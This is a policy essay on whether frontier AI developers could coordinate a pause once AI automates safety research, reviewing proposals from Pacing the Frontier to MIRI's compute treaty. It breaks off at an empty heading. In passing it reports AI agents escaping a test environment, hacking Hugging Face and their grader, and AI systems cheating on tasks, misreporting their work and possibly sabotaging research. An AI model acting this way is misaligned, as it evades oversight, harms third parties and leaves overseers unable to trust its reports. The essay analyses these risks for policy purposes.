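# Would a coordinated pause in frontier AI development be feasible when safety research becomes automated?

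## What would be paused, and what does it mean for safety research to become automated?

A coordinated pause in frontier AI development is a proposed agreement under which the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models would temporarily stop training more capable ones, each on the condition that the others do too. Governments might join the agreement, require it or police it. Campaigners first drew wide attention to the idea in March 2023, when they called for an immediate pause. By the summer of 2026, senior people inside the companies were instead asking for the means to slow down together around the point where AI systems take over AI research, including research on making those systems safe.

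### From pretraining to release

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, goes through roughly five stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, using many thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The company uses it internally, often before anyone outside has seen it, and finally releases it to customers. These stages overlap, since testing goes on throughout and a company can keep training a model after release.

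An agreement could apply to any of these stages. Training is the most conspicuous, because a single run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But a ban on new pretraining alone would let companies keep improving their existing models, which Chan and colleagues mention as a possible way around long training runs. A ban on release would slow development even less. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats release delays as a separate policy because a company that holds back a finished model for extra testing while it builds the next one has not slowed the growth of capabilities.

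That leaves internal use, the stage outsiders see least of. It is where a new model starts helping to build its successor.

### Two kinds of research, and who does them

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by finding a training method that produces a model that programs better with the same number of chips. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. Its central part is alignment research, which tries to make these systems pursue what people intend. Another safety problem is oversight, or how people can check the work of a system that is faster and in some respects more capable than they are.

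Capability research and safety research overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully is alignment research, but it also makes a better product. Stopping one kind of research while continuing the other still requires a line between them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) draws that line in terms of compute, the computing power a company uses to train and run its models. In the paper's illustrative example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 4% on all other research, and most of the rest on serving customers.

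Both kinds of research look much alike day to day. Someone picks a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it and decides what the result means. AI systems have been taking over these steps, starting with the middle ones. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) archived 70 comments that employees of AI companies published in July 2026, and two of the comments describe this change first-hand. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that the job a year earlier had meant writing code while the company's model, Claude, proposed additions, and that it now meant giving Claude high-level instructions and letting it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that every month models did more of the work on infrastructure, code optimisation, and the design and analysis of experiments.

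This is partial automation, in which AI systems do a growing share of the tasks and people are still needed for the rest. Under full automation, no task needs a person. Safety research counts as automated well before that point, once AI systems do most of the work that skilled human researchers used to do. Chan and colleagues cite one case in which AI systems, working on their own, produced better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. They also note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which is a problem if those systems will report on whether a safety method succeeded.

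Capability research may be automated before safety research. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, partly because it has many clear measures of success, such as whether a new training method is faster. Safety researchers often lack such a measure. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote in another of the archived comments that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

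Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. It is "full" when no human takes part. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems. Software makes the loop fast because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips require years of construction and manufacturing.

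Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which measures how growth in the workforce compares with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. After full automation, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* equals 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from a study by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI. If *r* held at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks. Too little compute for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months might well slow it. The data are also thin, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. The five-week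 figure is too uncertain to plan around, but it explains why people who take it seriously want an agreement ready beforehand.

### Stopping and slowing

The word "pause" covers several policies. Under a full pause, everyone in the agreement temporarily stops training or developing more capable frontier models. A conditional pause begins only when a measured condition, called the trigger, is met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, bases the pause on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

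Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Governments or companies could cap the compute used for capability research, restrict the use of AI systems in AI research, or limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period. A waiting period is a narrower restriction that bars a company from using a new model for capability research for a fixed time after training. The company may still test the model and use it for safety work. This restriction on internal use interrupts the loop in which AI systems help build more capable ones, without restricting the rest of the company's business.

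These policies would affect automated safety research differently. A rule against letting AI systems do AI research would also end automated safety research, unless it made an exception. A stop on training would limit safety researchers to the AI assistants they already had. Pacing would let them keep getting better assistants, but it would also keep giving everyone else more dangerous models.

### From "pause now" to "be able to slow down"

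The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, made the idea of a pause famous with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. AI research would continue, but the labs would turn it towards making existing systems safer and more reliable. They would also use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

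More than 30,000 people signed the letter, Aguirre reported a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024). Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described the labs' work as "still charging ahead", though the argument over the letter had deepened public unease. On the first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute itself conceded that no pause had materialised. The letter set a ceiling on model power and a minimum length for the pause, but it did not tie the pause to any test for dangerous capabilities, a gap that *Coordinated Pausing* notes in the moratorium calls of that time.

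Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to TIME, but it did not commit them to slowing down. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. That proposal did have an exit condition, a requirement to meet before development resumes. Individual companies had also made conditional promises to pause, but in July 2026 outside reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

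By then the companies had begun to talk about a collective mechanism instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates this shift to 4 June 2026, when Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and the employees' statement followed a week later.

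### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let them "deliberately pace" AI development once it is automated. It gives two reasons. The leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, which might push capabilities past anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is also under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

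Signing the open letter did not mean asking for a slowdown in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He said they want the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says choosing the word "pacing" over "pause" was one of the decisions that made so many signatures possible.

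*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, in the launch-day copy that akrolsmir archived, and 1,386 in a later copy. Of the first 1,134, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from all other employers combined. Mowshowitz relays a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which the signers make up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These are small minorities, but the signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer; Meta's chief AI scientist; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

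OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Amodei later wrote two essays about how to pace AI development. The second includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to the review by Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

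In their published comments, the signers disagree about whether a slowdown will be needed and whether it would help. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, may become urgent in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song of Meta calls pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be needed.

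They also differ on what a pause should target. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is unsure whether automated AI research is the right thing to pace, or the only thing. His colleague Brandon Houghton worries that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems, beyond independent scrutiny. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, objects that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Grace Atwood of Anthropic says that slowing down should redirect more research towards safety without reducing the pace of research.

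So the signatures are good evidence that people who would have to carry out a slowdown want the means to do it, but weak evidence that they would agree on when to use it. Lauren Deason of Meta, who also signed, wrote that much more clarity was needed about what the ability to pace means.

### What "feasible" has to mean

A coordinated pause could fail in at least five separate ways, and each gives a test of feasibility.

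1. **A recognisable trigger.** The parties need a measured condition, fixed in advance, that tells them the point has come. Otherwise they will argue about whether it has come while the loop is already running.
2. **Useful work in the time gained.** Researchers, human or artificial, have to learn something during the pause that makes later models safer and that they would not have learned in time without it.
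3. **Parties that hold to the agreement.** Companies and states have to keep their word when breaking it would pay, and the agreement has to survive rivals who never joined.
4. **Detection of cheating.** The others have to be able to notice a violation early enough to respond before the violator has gained much from it.
5. **A workable end.** The agreement needs an exit condition that developers can actually meet, and a way to resume without an immediate scramble to make up lost ground.

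A pause has to pass all five tests. If the safety research makes no progress, the agreement is only a delay, even if everyone keeps it and inspectors can verify it. The third and fifth tests are harder to pass with a full stop than with slower progress, because the parties give up more for every month it lasts. The fourth is harder with slower progress, because an inspector has to tell slow work from fast work rather than work from no work.

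## Why pause at that point rather than earlier, later or not at all?

A pause is worth only as much as the work people do during it, and how much they can do depends on the AI models they have. The case for pausing around the point where AI systems take over AI research rests on four premises:

1. Earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.
2. Models at this point are worth studying, and can do much of the safety research themselves.
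3. They cannot yet escape human control and cause a catastrophe.
4. Without an agreement, developers will pass through this stage quickly, because a model that can do safety research can also do capability research.

### Models worth studying

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing AI development rather than fully pausing it. He writes that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He says that looking for alignment risks in them felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he considers current models far more useful to study. He thinks the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability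 and developers spent that time on alignment.

Amodei runs a company that would have lost business by slowing down in 2023, so his verdict on that year suits his interests. It is still plausible for laboratory work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went after a target unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them, and researchers could not have studied such a case with any 2023 model.

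The argument that a 2023 pause would have come too early is much less convincing for laws and institutions. Signatories of the 2023 open letter also asked for shared safety protocols and outside audits, and people can start writing those without a highly capable model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that legislation, public deliberation and agreements between rival states take time, and that better AI cannot speed them up at will. A pause in 2023 may therefore have been reasonably timed for political work, even if it was too early for the experiments.

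### A range with two edges

In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a simple model to explain why the stage of development matters. The model has two levels that rise over time. The capability frontier is set by the most powerful system a developer has built, and the safety range extends up to the most powerful system the developer knows how to make safe. The developer's task is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

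AI labour can raise both the capability frontier and the level of capability that can be made safe. Besides the loop of recursive self-improvement, Carlsmith describes a safety loop, in which AI speeds up safety research, risk evaluation and the work of the institutions that govern AI. If AI labour goes only to capability research, the frontier soon passes anything that slow and scarce human researchers can make safe. Developers can respond by strengthening the safety loop, holding the frontier back, or both. The kind of pause discussed here is meant to hold the frontier still while the safety loop keeps running.

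In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith restates the idea from his earlier essay "AI for AI safety" that there is a "sweet spot" in which AI systems produce a great deal of good safety work but cannot do catastrophic harm. He expects such a stage because a system able to break free of human control would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such a system would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So somebody probably has systems good enough to do the research for at least some period before any loss of control.

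That argument has AI becoming a first-rate researcher before it becomes a dangerous hacker, but it includes no estimate of the time between the two. If the gap is a few weeks, a pause would have to begin almost as soon as AI reaches the first ability. The order could also be wrong, and there is some early evidence that it is. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, while Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, which OpenAI released later, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

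Amodei gives a rough idea of where the upper end of the range might be. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September 2026 essay, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). This is a guess about one kind of damage, but if it is about right, the range starts to close during 2027.

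People can raise the upper edge of the sweet spot, because better containment makes a system of a given ability less dangerous and better checks on its work make sabotage harder. Carlsmith therefore thinks developers could create a sweet spot even with AI systems that are actively plotting against them, if the checks are strong enough. He calls this approach very dangerous and would want it to be temporary.

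### What six months would buy

Some arithmetic shows what automation does to the value of a pause. The numbers are an illustration and come from no measurement. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of safety research and does that share *k* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. Work that used to take a month now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* months, so the overall speed-up is

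1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table uses *k* = 10, except in the last column, which shows the limit in which the AI's share takes no time.

| Share of safety research that AI does (*s*) | Overall speed-up | Former work done in a six-month pause | Same, with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 7 months | 7.5 months |
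| 0.5 | 1.8 | 11 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 21 months | 30 months |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 41 months | 120 months |

The work left to humans soon limits how much a pause yields. When AI does half the work, making the AI infinitely fast adds only one month to the yield, whereas raising its share from half to four fifths adds ten. A six-month pause in 2023, when *s* was close to zero, would have yielded roughly six months of work.

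These yields are optimistic because they hold only if the AI's work is as good as the work it replaces and there is enough compute for all the experiments. They also leave out checking. If people have to check everything the AI produces, that work counts toward the human share, and *s* is lower than it looks.

The formula also applies to capability research, including research that a company secretly continues during the pause. At *s* = 0.5, one month of cheating produces nearly two months of progress at the old pace. At *s* = 0.8 it produces three and a half months, and at 0.95 almost seven. To keep the gain below three months of old-pace progress, inspectors would have to catch the cheating within about 25 days if AI does 80% of capability research, and within 13 days if AI does 95%. A hidden project would probably have less compute than an open one, which would slow it down. But waiting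 for automation still increases both the value of a month of pause and the harm from a month of cheating.

Without a pause, safety research could fall behind capability research even as both speed up. Capability research is easier to score, so suppose AI does 95% of it but only half of safety research. By the same arithmetic, capabilities would advance 6.9 times as fast as before and safety research only 1.8 times as fast. For each step in capability, researchers would complete about a quarter of the safety work they used to.

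### Bostrom's late, short pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a late pause from a very different starting point. He asks what would be best for people alive today, nearly all of whom will otherwise die of age or disease within decades, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it arrives and doesn't kill them, because medicine then holds their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so it does so for any *x* below about 97%.

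Few people would want to launch at those odds if waiting could improve them. Waiting has a cost, however, since about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom's basic timing model weighs the two. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls exponentially at a rate *d* as safety research advances. The best time to launch is

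*t* = (1/*d*) × ln [ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *d*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or at once, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives a wait of about 8 months if the risk falls by 10% a year, two and a half years if it halves every year, and 15 months if it falls by 90% a year. Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon finishes the job.

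Bostrom's fuller model lets the rate of safety progress vary, because a steady rate is unrealistic. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its precursors. Once a system is technically ready, they can run it under controlled conditions and use its abilities for safety work, which he expects to produce a "safety windfall". He assumes weeks to months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and very little after that. On these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. In some scenarios, it is better to reach AGI faster so that the windfall comes sooner. Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", describes moving quickly to AGI and then slowing down once the system is ready.

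In another version, safety tests give some indication of how risky the system is, but they are unreliable. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing the tests and to wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. This rule is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Bostrom's model assumes the windfall, and the short pause follows largely from that assumption. He gives reasons for expecting the windfall but no data. His pause would start after AGI is ready but before anyone deploys it at scale, which is later than most proposals suggest. Anyone who doubts that a company could safely keep such a system in a laboratory for a year has reason to want an earlier pause.

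The model also counts only people alive today. If future generations count, extinction becomes far worse relative to a few years' delay, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can then be worthwhile. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online for discussion, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said other important factors affect the best timeline. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

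Bostrom is also wary of pauses in practice, and lists fourteen ways one could backfire. A pause too early may persuade people that pausing is pointless, so that they refuse when it would help. He thinks the simplest late pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, since that needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level as dangerous systems came within reach, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

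### Stopping before AI can do the research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop much sooner. According to Bostrom's summary, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. They think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present knowledge. MIRI's technical governance team, which has drafted an international agreement, also wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, arguing that afterwards would be too late.

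The risk of cheating is a reason to pause earlier, before research is automated. At that stage, a month of secret research yields about a month of progress, and inspectors have time to find it. An early pause also means nobody has to recognise the exact moment when a later pause should begin, or trust research done by AI systems that might be sabotaging it.

Amodei's point about weak models was a good answer to this view in 2023. By his own account it no longer is, because there is already more to study in current models than researchers have had time for. A pause today would not be too early for laboratory work, though it might still be too early to get the most out of automated researchers.

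A better reason not to pause earlier is that the pause would have to last longer. In the illustration, research that takes six months when AI does four fifths of the work takes 21 months when people work without AI. If the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it could take decades. They propose a treaty with no time limit and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses might eventually guide the world through the transition.

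Carlsmith accepts part of the case for stopping early. He writes that if the world could hold capabilities back to an extreme degree, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which for a while would plausibly be human. But he doubts that the world can do this, and thinks it unwise to count on a sustained global pause. The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends heavily on how long governments could maintain it. Stopping early looks better if they could manage twenty years, but if they could manage only six months, most of the benefit would come from having AI researchers to put to work.

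### Not slowing down at all

Others object to slowing down at any stage, a position Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe before arguing against it. The objectors say that safety researchers need powerful systems both to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and to help with the work, so slowing the frontier would slow safety research too. It would also delay cures and economic growth. And if an intelligence explosion is coming, they argue, the first country to reach it might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate all the others.

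Safety research's dependence on frontier models is a problem for completely stopping development, because on Bostrom's assumptions the fast safety progress with existing systems would end after about a year. It is a smaller problem for pacing development.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing because it leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models stays at the frontier for half as long, and researchers have half as much time to study it and work with it before the next one replaces it. By the time any given level of capability arrives, they have done less safety research than they would have at the slower pace. Better models do not make up for the lost time, since researchers have the same models at each level of capability either way.

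They add that much of safety research consists of measuring how dangerous a system is. A warning is of little use to a developer who would lose too much by stopping. Solving alignment also would not prevent someone from misusing an obedient AI, or deter a country from starting a war to keep its rival from getting one.

Their reply to the strategic argument is less secure. They describe the racers' view as a game between two countries in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. Whatever the other country does, each does better by racing, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. They cut the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. They conclude that racing is no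 longer the dominant strategy.

By their own numbers, though, a country loses nothing by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. They warn against putting much weight on the exact figures, and the conclusion depends on the further claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They think agreements with verification and enforcement could strengthen that effect. Without such agreements, a government that expects its rival to race has little reason to pause.

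### If no explosion is near

The timing argument also assumes that AI capabilities will soon grow explosively. If AI research speeds up only gradually, capabilities may stay in the useful range for years, and ordinary regulation might be enough. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion seriously, but their paper also contains much of the evidence against it.

Their estimate that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half comes from a standard model in the economics of innovation:

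d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software is equivalent to more researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Progress then accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. With the average estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes about four and a half months, and nine doublings, slightly more than the tenfold rise requires, take about 17 months.

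The estimates of *r* are uncertain, with 90% credible intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2 in the three subfields. Two of these intervals include values below 1. The historical data also come from years when compute grew very fast, so more chips may have made possible some of the gains attributed to software, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

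Several other things could hold progress back. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. Reinforcement learning helps make up for this in mathematics and programming, but progress in biology may have to wait for slow and costly experiments.

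A July 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues examines the point at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues draw on it to conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough for that, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its successors. Both could be right, because AI may already be speeding up research a great deal while further acceleration still depends on more chips and more people.

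Slower AI progress would weaken the fourth premise most, because developers would have longer to use each generation of models for safety research before the next one arrived. The models could still do harm, since the attack on Hugging Face happened without an intelligence explosion. If the sceptics are right, a pause that begins on a fixed date would still require the same sacrifice, whereas a pause with a trigger that is never met would require only preparation.

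## What designs for such a pause have been put forward?

Since 2023, scholars, campaigners and AI companies have proposed several sets of rules for pausing or pacing AI development, ranging from a worldwide treaty to a two-week delay inside one company. Most leave an important question open, such as who checks compliance or when development may resume.

### Stopping when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023. Their pause can happen many times, once for every discovery of a sufficiently dangerous ability. It has five steps:

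1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer analyses the dangerous capability and puts safety precautions in place.
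5. Work resumes only when the models reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, the developer halts training runs on the failed model, postpones scheduled ones and stops deploying it. It restricts customers' access to similar models already on the market, and it stops publishing related research so that others cannot quickly copy the capability. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that developers should stop the related research altogether. They also want participants not to release frontier models openly, because nobody can recall a model that anyone may download.

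Work on dissimilar models may continue, but the scheme does not define similarity. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria and leave the choice to later research. Frontier models have much in common, so a broad definition would stop the whole field, while a narrow one would let a rival train a slightly different model with the same dangerous ability. The scheme also sets no danger threshold. Alaga and Schuett want one high enough to make pauses rare and low enough to catch every model that could do severe harm, and they call this one of the hardest parts of the proposal.

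Alaga and Schuett designed their proposal for safety research done by people, and one of their precautions fits poorly with automated research. They want the developer to immediately contain a model that fails the test, for example by cutting it off from all networks, and to protect it against theft, eventually perhaps with military-grade security. But that model may also be the developer's best research assistant. To use it during the pause, researchers would have to run their experiments inside the containment.

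By default, nobody checks whether developers comply. Companies could set up whistleblower programmes, or give an outside body the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. How much checking there is depends on which of the scheme's four versions the developers adopt, as the summary of *Coordinated Pausing* sets out:

- **Voluntary:** each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
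- **By agreement:** the participating developers jointly promise to pause under certain conditions.
- **Through a shared auditor:** one organisation tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails.
- **By law:** the state requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The voluntary version discourages thorough testing, because a developer that tests thoroughly is more likely to find something that obliges it to stop. A shared auditor reduces that incentive by running the tests instead of the developer. It also solves the problem of notification, since the contracts can entitle the auditor to warn everyone at once. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, a major obstacle, but they add that using a third party may ease the conflict. Only the legal version could bind a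 developer that doesn't want to take part.

### How much political will is available

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, set out four plans, A to D, for different levels of political will. Plan A, which needs the most, assumes enough will for a strong international agreement that would end most of the race and allow a long slowdown with heavy investment in safety. Plan B assumes no such agreement, but the US government makes it a priority to win time for American companies, and they use some of that time for safety.

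Plan C assumes that governments do little and that the leading company takes the danger seriously. That company uses its lead for safety by slowing or stopping capability research until a less careful rival has nearly caught up. In Plan D, even the leading company will not do this, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can with the resources it is given.

Plan C, the kind of pause Bostrom considers simplest, would be short. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reports Amodei's estimate that the American laboratories are usually a few months apart and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If AI did four fifths of safety research, as in the previous section's illustration, a three-month lead would yield about 11 months of work at the old pace. That would be useful if the remaining problems are modest, but the pause would use up the lead, so the company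 could not pause again if the next model turned out to be dangerous.

Anthropic proposed another kind of condition in June 2026, when it said that it would slow or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. Unlike a pause triggered by a failed safety test, this one depends on what rivals do, so a model could show alarming abilities without setting it off, and the companies could in principle pause before any model had shown them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse.

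That criticism is fair if the offer stands alone. But any mutual agreement has to start with parties who would hold back if the others did, and a public offer shows rivals and governments that one such party exists. The offer still doesn't name anyone to verify the slowdown, list the companies whose refusal would count, or set a date by which they have to answer.

### A treaty with a ceiling on compute

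MIRI's technical governance team has put forward the most detailed proposal for a full stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would aim to include every other country. An executive council, initially made up of only those two countries, would govern the agreement. The stop would begin when the treaty took effect, whether or not a dangerous model had appeared.

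The treaty divides training runs by the total number of operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with the coalition's approval and under its monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues propose a low limit. They cite estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download. Both 2025 models would therefore be four or five times over the limit. The team chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic.

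The coalition would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the largest unmonitored cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the threshold for requiring approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for prohibition. A small laboratory could therefore secretly carry out runs that require approval, but it could hardly carry out a prohibited one without combining several clusters.

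A ceiling on training compute becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If better methods tripled what a given amount of compute could achieve every year, then after four years a run at the ceiling would produce a model as capable as one trained with 81 times as much compute today. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce these bans through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. The bans are the weaker half of the design because forbidden research is much harder to find than a building full of chips.

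People could keep using existing AI systems, and safety researchers would keep today's models as assistants but get no better ones while the treaty lasted. The treaty would last until the critical alignment problems were solved, possibly decades. Countries that refused to join could face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt projects to build superintelligence if necessary.

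Scher and colleagues propose a broad coalition because they think a narrower one might not gain enough time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did. Neither is enough if the work takes decades. They concede that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. The treaty is a strict form of what Greenblatt calls Plan A.

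### A speed limit in law

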